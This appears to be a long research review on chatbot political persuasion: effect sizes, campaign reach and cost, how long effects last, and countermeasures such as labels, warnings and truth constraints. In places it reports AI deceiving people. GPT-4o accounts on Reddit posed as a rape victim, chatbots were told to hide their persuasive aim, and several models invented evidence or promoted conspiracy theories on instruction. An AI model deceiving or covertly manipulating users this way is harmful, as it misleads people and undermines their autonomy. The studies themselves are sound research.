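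Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 SD, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 SD. On a question with two possible answers, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. If the three groups were about equal in size, the margin of error on each effect is at most about 0.09 SD. The covert chatbot may therefore have had no effect, or one as large as 0.12 SD, a third of the open conversation's effect.

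Covert arguments may still be strong, because the chatbot could make them only when the policy came up, and people use chatbots mostly for other things. If the policy came up for one person in ten, and the covert argument moved that person as far as an open conversation would have, the average across the group would be 0.036 SD, almost exactly what Kalla found. But the average would also be about that low if the policy came up for everyone and the arguments hardly worked.

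The difference matters if a chatbot's owner has it raise the topic unprompted. Jacob Teeny, a persuasion researcher at Northwestern, gave Science News the example of someone who asks about dinner and is told by the chatbot that the dish is Kamala Harris's favourite. Kalla's chatbot didn't do this. One that did so for eight weeks might persuade more people, or it might annoy them into switching to another chatbot.

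Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbots cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. The experiment is the best available evidence on changing opponents' minds, since it comes from weeks of ordinary use. But both results measure attitudes rather than behaviour. The experiment also didn't test mobilisation, which accounted for most of the extra signatures in the petition experiments, because the chatbot always argued against the person's own view. A real effect of one percentage point would also matter if the chatbot had tens of millions of users, since some elections are decided by less.

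### From 100,000 texts to a few dozen people

Campaigns can't make people talk either, but they can send the first message. In the 2026 American midterms, a growing number used LLMs to text voters, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. The campaign supplies approved material and instructions, and the AI can hold thousands of conversations in a day. It records what voters care about and in some cases tries to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in a heavily Republican part of West Virginia, used AI this way. He told CBS News he was "personally pretty against AI" but wanted voters to feel that somebody was listening.

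The number of people such a campaign persuades is

people contacted × share who reply × share who stay × effect on those who stay.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives figures for two of these, citing CBS News. In one campaign, 1.7% of targeted voters replied to the chatbot, and 10–20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. That reply rate seems typical. Subtext, a company that sells this kind of texting, reports a 2% response to nearly 71,000 texts, or about 1,400 replies.

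The campaign's figures don't include the effect on those who stayed, so the table borrows the 21 percentage points from Kalla's open conversation.

| Step | Share of the previous step | People |
|---|---|---|
| Receive a text | | 100,000 |
| Reply | 1.7% | 1,700 |
| Stay for an hour or more | 10–20% | 170–340 |
| Change their stated opinion | 21% | 36–71 |

So 100,000 texts might change the stated opinions of a few dozen people. The 21% is probably too high for a campaign, because Kalla's participants had joined a study, while the people who reply to a campaign presumably include supporters with no opinion to change and people who want the texts to stop. The hour may also overstate how much people engaged, since somebody can spread five short texts over an hour. But Lin and colleagues' chatbots moved voters in six minutes, so the campaign may have persuaded some people who left sooner. If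 all 1,700 had responded like Kalla's participants, the total would be 357.

An earlier version of Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' paper on AI and professional canvassers, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), cites research entitled *For digital mass persuasion, exposure matters more than persuasiveness*. The calculation shows why that can be true. A persuader who convinced everyone who stayed would do about five times as well as the chatbot in the table, while a campaign that got everyone to reply to the same chatbot and stay would do 300 to 600 times as well. An advert that changed the vote of only one viewer in a thousand would still change 100 votes if all 100,000 people saw it.

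### Did only 73 people in 8,000 agree to talk?

Researchers at Yale got a similarly low response when they ran Facebook adverts that offered people $1 to talk about politics with an AI. The adverts went to 8,000 people, and 73 of them exchanged at least two rounds of messages with it. These figures come from a news feature that *Science* published on 20 August 2026, which the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 summarises in *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026).

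That is 0.9%, with a margin of error of about 0.2 points. "Agreed" is misleading, because most of the other 7,927 probably scrolled past the advert without considering the offer. In the Taboola study of commercial adverts, only 0.65% to 0.76% of views led to a click, and clicking takes less effort than holding a conversation. By that standard, 0.9% is a respectable response, although the dollar must have helped.

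The Yale figure is good evidence that online adverts are a slow way to find people to talk to, but weak evidence that people are unusually reluctant to discuss politics with an AI. To show that, the researchers would have needed a second set of adverts offering $1 to discuss politics with a person.

### The price of a persuaded voter

Low reply rates limit how many people a chatbot can persuade, but they don't necessarily make it expensive. Simon reports that Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of persuading one voter at $48 to $75 with an LLM, compared with $100 with traditional campaign methods. That is a saving of about a quarter to a half, including the cost of reaching people.

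PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* describes one of Chen and colleagues' comparisons. Some participants watched a three-minute video in which a teacher gave personal reasons for supporting an immigration policy. Others talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which posed as a human with one group and identified itself as an AI with another. A control group watched a video on an unrelated subject. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is old by the standards of late 2026, and a newer model might persuade a larger share of the people it talks to, which would lower the cost per person persuaded.

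The cost of getting people to talk could push the cost per persuaded voter back up, since that figure is the cost of one conversation divided by the share of conversations that succeed. If one in twenty succeeds, $48 to $75 per persuaded voter means each conversation costs $2.40 to $3.75. The advantage over traditional methods disappears if conversations become a third more expensive at the upper estimate, or about twice as expensive at the lower one. That could easily happen as a campaign grows, because the people who most enjoy talking about politics will reply first.

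Suppose each text in the table's campaign costs 3 cents. The 100,000 texts would then cost $3,000, or $42 to $84 for each of the 36 to 71 people who changed their stated opinion, which is close to Chen and colleagues' range. If the conversations changed the opinions of 5% of those who stayed instead of 21%, the cost per person persuaded would be about $180 to $350. A campaign could therefore get good value from its chatbot and still persuade very few people. Once it has texted everyone on its list, spending more won't produce many more conversations.

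These are prices for changing an opinion, and a vote would cost more because some of the people who change their minds don't vote.

### Checking the turnout records

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that checks the effect of AI outreach against turnout records. A campaign in the United States could run one by withholding its chatbot from a random share of voters, since officials there record who voted, though not for whom.

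In the nearest equivalent, *Efficacy of Text Messaging in Activating Hard-to-Reach Voters*, Sweeney and Visnaw tested whether one ordinary text message could get inactive voters to update their registration. In Rhode Island, at least 10% of those who were sent the text updated their registration, compared with 9% of those who weren't sent it. In Ohio, the figures were 5% and 4%, a statistically significant difference.

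One percentage point of 100,000 people is 1,000, many times the 36 to 71 in the chatbot example. The comparison is rough because updating a registration is easier than changing one's mind about a policy, and because the published percentages are rounded. But a plain reminder can work even on people who never reply. A campaign that wants its supporters to vote might gain more from reminding all of them than from having long conversations with a few.

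Researchers have also tested chatbots that inform voters without taking a side. Macdonald (2026), writing for the University of Toronto, describes three experiments by Semra Sevi and colleagues. They invited nearly 2,900 voters under 35 with no party affiliation to talk with a chatbot about where the parties stood. The chatbot tailored the conversation to each person's priorities, and the researchers found large gains in knowledge. Young people vote less than older people, and Sevi wondered whether clearer information might narrow the gap. Voters can know where the parties stand and still not vote, so gains in knowledge don't answer that question.

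A turnout trial would be difficult if the campaign randomised everyone on its list. Suppose a conversation raises turnout by 5 percentage points among people who stay for it. At the rates in the table, those people are at most 0.34% of everyone texted, so turnout across the whole list would rise by at most 0.017 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that, the campaign would need around 135 million people in each group, assuming about half of them vote.

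A much better test would wait until people were already chatting, then have the chatbot encourage a random half of them to vote and discuss something neutral with the rest. Detecting the same 5-point effect would take about 1,600 people in each group. Finding them would require roughly one to two million texts, which a large campaign could send.

### Did AI persuasion fail in the 2026 midterms?

Without such trials, people have looked for AI persuasion in election results. Tadepalli argues that if AI were more persuasive than experts, its effects should be visible by now, since every campaign and intelligence agency can use it. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts in the 2026 midterms, about 90% of it on the Republican side. The Republicans lost badly, and polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli reasons that if AI messages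 had won voters over late in the campaign, the Republicans should have beaten their polls.

Election totals can't support this conclusion. Nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the adverts, and they might have lost by more. Polls can be wrong by several points because pollsters misjudge who will turn out or because one party's supporters are more willing to answer. A four-point polling error would hide an advertising effect of less than one point. A poll taken after months of adverts also already includes any effect they had.

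The same reasoning could produce the opposite answer. Parsi, a Democrat, used an AI chatbot to text voters. If other Democrats did the same, someone could credit their chatbots with the four points that the polls missed, on equally poor evidence.

AI-made adverts are also a bad test of what the experiments measured, because they show every viewer the same thing and can't respond when a viewer disagrees. As with the commercial adverts that companies have tested, AI may just make them cheaper to produce. Voters may even distrust an advert because AI made it. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* describes a study by the foundation of an American political consultants' association, in which researchers added AI disclaimers to a mixture of real and fake videos. Voters were significantly more distrustful of videos with a disclaimer. If labelled adverts did badly in 2026, the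 label may have been part of the reason.

The low response to AI texts supports Tadepalli's case much better, because it comes from the kind of conversation that the experiments tested. It shows that the campaign reached few people, but it doesn't show that the chatbot failed to persuade those who stayed. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that some people in the industry consider AI's ability to answer voters' questions and collect their concerns revolutionary, while others think political texts are a limited and annoying tool that AI won't improve. A campaign that mainly wants to learn what voters care about may be satisfied with 1,700 replies, even if it changes hardly anyone's mind.

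Tadepalli attributes the gap between experiments and campaigns to conditions that make persuasion easier in experiments. People who sign up have agreed to give their attention, the AI can write long paragraphs, and participants trust it by default. These explanations are plausible. Tadepalli also suggests that people willing to take part don't hold their beliefs very strongly, but this fits the evidence less well. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, opinions shifted even among people with strong partisan identities, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*.

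### Fake accounts and a test on Reddit

Tadepalli's other evidence concerns *influence operations*, covert campaigns that use fake accounts or fake news sites to sway opinion, often on behalf of a government. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on operations run from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. None of the five operations in its first report scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads. Tadepalli adds that many operations used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

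This is again evidence about reach, since the operators could produce as much text as they liked but hardly anyone read it. But the first report covers only operations that OpenAI discovered, all from 2024 or earlier and using much weaker models. An operation that blended in well enough to persuade people might also be harder to discover. This doesn't show that successful operations exist, but it makes a list of failures less reassuring.

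More recently, the Midas Project found hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting Nvidia sell to China. Tadepalli doubts that they changed anyone's mind. That is a reasonable guess about posts from unknown accounts, but nobody measured their effect.

The best counterexample is a study that Linch describes, in which researchers in Zurich ran GPT-4o accounts on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, where people post opinions and invite others to challenge them. The users weren't paid and didn't know they were in a study. The AI accounts were at the 98th percentile of the forum's users for how often they changed people's minds. They also lied about who they were, with one claiming to be a rape victim and another a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers abandoned the study after a backlash.

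Linch considers the experiment unethical but also more realistic, because people who misuse AI persuasion won't follow ethical rules either. Its result doesn't contradict the low reply rates. People on r/ChangeMyView have asked for counterarguments, so the AI didn't have to win their attention, and they are probably more willing than most to change their minds. The experiment also measured only what they said in a discussion, not what they did afterwards. But it shows that AI persuasion can work outside paid studies if it reaches people who already want to argue.

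### When voters start the conversation

Voters also go to chatbots themselves. Higher Ground Labs, an American organisation that supports campaign technology, held a discussion of the California primary in June 2026. *A debrief from Higher Ground’s California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (2026) cites a New York Times report that a significant number of voters had, for the first time, turned to chatbots for help deciding how to vote. One voter, in the city of Corona, felt overwhelmed by 61 candidates for governor.

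The reach calculation looks very different for this voter, because nobody has to send 100,000 texts to start the conversation and someone with a ballot to fill in has a reason to stay. The voter is also about to act, whereas participants in an experiment may have weeks to forget what they heard. Most people faced with 61 names have firm opinions about very few of them. The readers in the bookshop experiment were in a similar position, and the persuasive chatbot steered most of them to a sponsored book.

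Kalla's experiment only partly shows what would happen if such a chatbot were biased. The chatbot in the experiment made its covert arguments in passing, about a policy on which participants already had a view. A voter who asks whom to support is inviting advice, much as the investors did when they asked a chatbot about two funds. The AI company has far more control over the answer than the campaigns, which can't dictate it but may try to influence it by publishing material for chatbots to find, as companies already do for their products.

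To measure the effect on behaviour, a company would have to vary its chatbot's answers at random during a real election and compare people's votes. Few voters would accept that, and the secret ballot would hide how each person voted. Researchers could instead use a mock ballot with real but unfamiliar candidates, which would at least show how much a chatbot influences the choices of people who ask for its help.

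## How long do the effects last, and what weakens them?

Most persuaders need their influence to last. A campaign that talks to a voter in September needs the effect to last until November, and a charity would like this year's donor to give again next year. Duration hardly matters when someone asks a chatbot whom to vote for with the ballot already in hand, because they will act within minutes. Few researchers have checked whether the effects last, and most existing follow-ups measured only attitudes. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* recommends studies that track people over time.

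### Ten months after the conversation

The longest follow-up comes from the contests between AI and human persuaders. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues sent a new survey to everyone the persuaders had talked with. Of the roughly 4,050 people from the three policy contests, 2,782 answered, typically ten months after their conversation. People from the donation contest received another £1 bonus and again decided how much of it to give to Save the Children.

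| | Straight after the conversation | At the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on attitudes (points out of 100) | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Human persuaders' effect on attitudes | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) |
| AI's lead over canvassers in donations (pence) | 14.7 | 1.4 (−2.2 to 5.0) |

At follow-up, AI was still 1.5 points ahead of the human persuaders, whose effect on attitudes was no longer detectable. Hackenburg and colleagues calculate that AI had kept 14% of its effect and the humans 5%. That difference doesn't show that persuasion by AI lasts better, because the uncertainty interval for the humans is wide enough that they could have kept a quarter of their effect.

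Most of the loss probably happens early. One month after the first experiment in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained. If the effect had kept fading at that rate, almost none of it would have been left after ten months. The two projects used different models and issues, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a campaign should hold its conversations close to polling day.

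Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect that lasts for months is hard to explain as people telling researchers what they wanted to hear. That argument is reasonable for the 1.9 points that remained, but the other 11 points could partly reflect politeness, along with real changes of mind that wore off.

Of the follow-ups covered here, only the donation one measured behaviour. About four and a half months after the contest, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on the new donation. The AI may still have had a lead over the canvassers of up to 5 pence, a third of its original lead. The follow-up also can't show whether people had forgotten the appeal or felt they had already done enough.

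Fading effects matter less for a one-off act than for an opinion. Save the Children keeps the money from the original contest, and a signature stays on a petition even if the signer loses interest. Fading is a bigger problem for a charity that depends on monthly donors or a campaign that needs people to vote in the autumn.

### Conspiracy beliefs that stayed changed

The best-known evidence of a lasting effect comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo then spent about eight minutes responding to that evidence. In the first of two experiments, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in a control group that discussed an unrelated topic. Belief had not changed significantly again ten days or two months later, and the confidence interval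 at two months allowed for a rebound of at most 2.3 points. The researchers measured beliefs and some intentions to act, but not behaviour.

Those figures predate a correction. *Science* issued an expression of concern because the paper and the published analysis used different criteria for screening participants (Phelan, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*). In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted corrected data, with 2,044 believers in the main analyses instead of 2,190. They still report that belief fell by about 20% and that the effect remained after two months.

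Changes in feelings about political parties were much less durable. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Americans chat with an AI that played a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with participants on an issue they had picked. Most people feel warmer towards their own party than towards the other one. Chatting with an AI opponent that agreed with them narrowed that gap by 5.3 points more than chatting with an AI from their own party that agreed with them. When 1,627 participants answered again at least four weeks later, the difference was no longer detectable.

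One effect did last. People whose own side's chatbot had disagreed with them still saw their party's position as further from their own, though the effect had shrunk from 5.4 points to 3.9. The conversations had never changed people's own positions, so the study can't show whether such a change would have lasted.

Intentions faded too. The chatbots in the vaccine trial by Sehgal and colleagues had lost most of their effect after 45 days.

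Two studies with shorter follow-ups found longer-lasting effects, again in what people said about themselves. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), people described themselves as humbler about their own opinions after a conversation with an AI, and the effect was just as large 14 days later. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), people talked with an AI programmed to favour moral rules. The resulting shift partly faded within two weeks, but they stayed well above their starting point. Two weeks is too short to tell whether these changes would outlast the ones that faded within a month.

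Nobody has tested why the effects on conspiracy beliefs lasted when those on policy attitudes and feelings about parties did not, so any explanation is conjecture. The AI may have removed the reason for the conspiracy belief. If Maria thinks the moon landing was faked because the flag seems to wave, and an AI explains the flag, her reason doesn't come back by itself. But her view of the state pension rests on many things that a conversation about pensions would not address.

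What people hear afterwards may also matter. Someone who has warmed to the other party will soon see it attacked in the news, but few people hear a new argument about the moon landing in a typical month. The conspiracy study also stopped at two months, so the effect may have faded later. But timing can't fully explain the difference, because more than half of the change in policy attitudes had disappeared after one month. A fairer comparison would use the same AI to argue about a conspiracy theory and a policy, and follow up on the same dates.

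### Ten questions with the same persuader

A campaign could try to offset the fading by talking to people again. Hackenburg and colleagues say future work should test whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it. *Talk2AI* (2026) provides data for studying this, collected from people who discussed the same topic with the same AI model over four weeks.

Repetition can also make the AI less persuasive. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz with two options per question. For each question, a persuader in a chat window argued for either the right or the wrong option, chosen at random. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, who earned money for succeeding. Quiz takers knew that the persuader could be a human or an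 AI and might not be helpful. Because their answers affected their pay, the quiz measured behaviour, though with little at stake.

| Persuader | Quiz takers who followed it to the right answer | Quiz takers who followed it to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% |
| Paid participant | 85.1% | 35.4% |

People who took the quiz alone got 29.8% of the answers wrong, so many of those who appeared to follow a misleading persuader would have made the mistake anyway.

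On the first question, Claude was about 13 points more successful than the human persuaders. Its success then fell by about 1 point per question while the humans' success held steady, which implies a lead of around 4 points by the tenth question. The decline was clearest when Claude argued for the wrong answer (1.6 points per question). When it argued for the right answer, the decline was 0.5 points per question and could have been chance.

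Quiz takers seem to have learned that Claude was unreliable. After they had stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, the rate at which they followed Claude dropped from 72.6% to 60.5%. With human persuaders, the rate barely changed after the same experience (60.0% to 59.1%), which makes it less likely that the drop occurred just because well-informed people have this experience more often. People may also have tired of Claude's style, since another AI model that rated the chats found many more repetitive phrases in Claude's messages than in the humans'.

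The result also depended on the model. In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 began about 7 points above the human persuaders of the first experiment but lost 0.8 points per question, enough to erase its lead by the end. Overall, it was not significantly more persuasive than the humans, although it was better at misleading people.

Both models date from 2024, and people may find it harder to tell when newer ones are misleading them. The quiz also gave people unusually good chances to learn, because the AI argued for the wrong answer about half the time. A scammer's chatbot, by contrast, could give accurate, helpful answers for weeks before giving one false answer about a bank transfer.

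### Arguing back

Arguing is one way to resist persuasion, and people seem less inclined to argue with a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An LLM wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking with another person. Those who believed they were talking with an AI argued less and changed their opinions more. In pilot studies, people described an AI's position as fixed, which would make arguing with it seem pointless. The experiments measured opinions, so they don't show whether behaviour changed.

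This doesn't seem to happen on every topic. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) reports that conversations with an AI reduced conspiracy beliefs even when people thought it was human. People may defend a conspiracy theory equally hard against a person or an AI, but not bother to defend evening exercise against an AI.

If Tomaino is right, telling people they are talking with an AI could make them slightly easier to persuade. That would be a problem for lawmakers, who have mostly relied on this kind of disclosure.

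### Labels that change nothing and warnings that help

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans each read a message that GPT-4o had written in support of a policy. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. It made no significant difference whether the researchers attributed them to an expert AI, a human policy expert or nobody. Compared with no label, the AI label changed the effect by 0.1 points, give or take 1.8. It also had no significant effect on people's intention to share the message, but the study didn't measure actual sharing. Calling the AI an "expert" may have offset some of the suspicion that a plainer label would arouse.

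Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are talking with an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a notice informing people of this on 1,500 people in Britain, who discussed a policy with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. Attitudes moved by 12.6 points without a notice and 13.1 with one. At least 98% of people in every group realised they were talking with an AI, so the notice gave them hardly any new information.

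A third group saw the same notice along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. Their attitudes moved by only 6.3 points, and they argued back more and thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot. Some of this protection probably came from learning that the chatbot had orders to conceal something, so a campaign that was open about its aims might lose less of its effect. Participants had to chat for at least two rounds, but on a real campaign's website, some people would read the notice and leave. The chatbot would then have no chance to persuade them, and the campaign's low reach would fall further.

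A much vaguer warning had a similar effect. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told people in a few sentences that someone can instruct an AI to persuade or manipulate, and that it may present only one side. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced the change in attitudes by 48.1% (36.8% to 59.5%). That was only about 2 points out of 100, because the chatbots had not changed people's attitudes much.

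The percentage may understate how much a warning protects people. The chatbots mostly argued against people's existing views, and people who give a strong answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, whatever happens in between. Neither experiment had a group with a neutral chat, so the measured persuasion includes this drift, which a warning can't prevent. Without the drift, the same 2 points would be a larger share of the effect.

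In one of the experiments, also telling some people which side the chatbot would take made no detectable difference. Realising that an AI could have an agenda may be enough. Nearly all the outcomes were attitudes. The other experiment averaged four attitude questions with a choice about which of two non-profits should get $100, so it's impossible to tell from the average whether the warning affected the donation.

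More elaborate training may work too. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who had played the part of an LLM in training were less likely to be persuaded by an AI in three scenarios, one of them about choosing a hotel. Their odds of being persuaded were 42% lower. If half of people would go along with the AI without the training, about 37% would with it. The result was only just statistically significant, and it combined all three scenarios, so it doesn't establish how well the training works in any one of them.

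Warnings may help less when people are shopping. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, most people chose a promoted book despite a warning and "Sponsored" labels.

### When a warning protects a mistake

Suspicion can also make people reject good information. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most economists on an issue such as whether rent control works. ChatGPT, instructed to be truthful, then argued for the economists' view. Some participants had first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The stronger version of this message reduced persuasion by 28% (16% to 40%), and the share who completely reversed their view fell from 34.4% to 22.1%.

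People who had read the stronger message wrote more and argued more, so the habit Tomaino describes can change. But here the effect was to protect beliefs that most economists think are wrong. A similar message about a health service's chatbot might make parents less willing to trust correct information about a vaccine. The study measured only beliefs and attitudes.

Orchinik and Rand found no significant loss of trust in AI after their more neutral warning. They didn't test whether the warning makes people ignore accurate advice, which they list as a question for future work.

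### Restricting the AI to accurate claims

Warnings rely on people to protect themselves, but people are poor at spotting false claims. In the contests about policy, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. An alternative is to restrict what the AI may say.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued either for or against it. GPT-4o could make things up in one experiment, but in another it was told to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

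| GPT-4o's instructions | Belief after it argued for the theory | Belief after it argued against the theory | False claims when arguing for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to invent evidence | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 22.8% |
| Accurate claims only | +4.6 points | −11.0 points | 5.9% |

The restriction reduced the AI's ability to spread a conspiracy theory by almost two-thirds but had little effect on its ability to debunk one. The two experiments had separately recruited participants, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

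In about 15% of the conversations in which the AI was meant to promote the theory, it failed to do so and often argued against it instead. Belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in these conversations, which accounts for part of the improvement. When the AI did argue for the theory, it was still 64% as persuasive as the unrestricted version. It could mislead people with true facts by leaving out context, and a fact-checker who examined each claim separately would have found little wrong.

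Whoever writes the AI's instructions can leave out the restriction. Some models refuse to persuade even without it. When told to promote a theory, GPT-5.2 usually argued against it, and belief fell by 14.0 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied and raised belief by between 16 and 23 points.

Corrections can reverse the effect, at least immediately afterwards. After a version of GPT-4o without safeguards had raised belief by 13.6 points, people had a second conversation in which they learned that the AI had misled them and saw its false claims rebutted. Their belief was then 5.8 points lower than at the start. This correction came within minutes, whereas someone misled by a chatbot outside the study might never see one.

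### What people were willing to post

All of those results concern beliefs. In their last experiment, Costello and colleagues came closer to measuring behaviour by asking 1,272 people to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. Nobody posted anything, because the researchers didn't want to spread conspiracy theories.

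When the AI argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2 percentage points. Promoting the theory had much less effect on posting. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23 points, but the share willing to post in support rose by only 8.8 percentage points, which was not quite statistically significant. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation.

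Changes in belief and in willingness to share were still related, with a correlation of 0.41 among people whose AI had promoted the theory and 0.34 among those whose AI had argued against it. These correlations compare individuals, whereas those in the petition experiments compared the average effects of different chatbots, so the results don't conflict. Someone whose belief has risen from 50 to 70 out of 100 may be more inclined to post than before and still decide not to.
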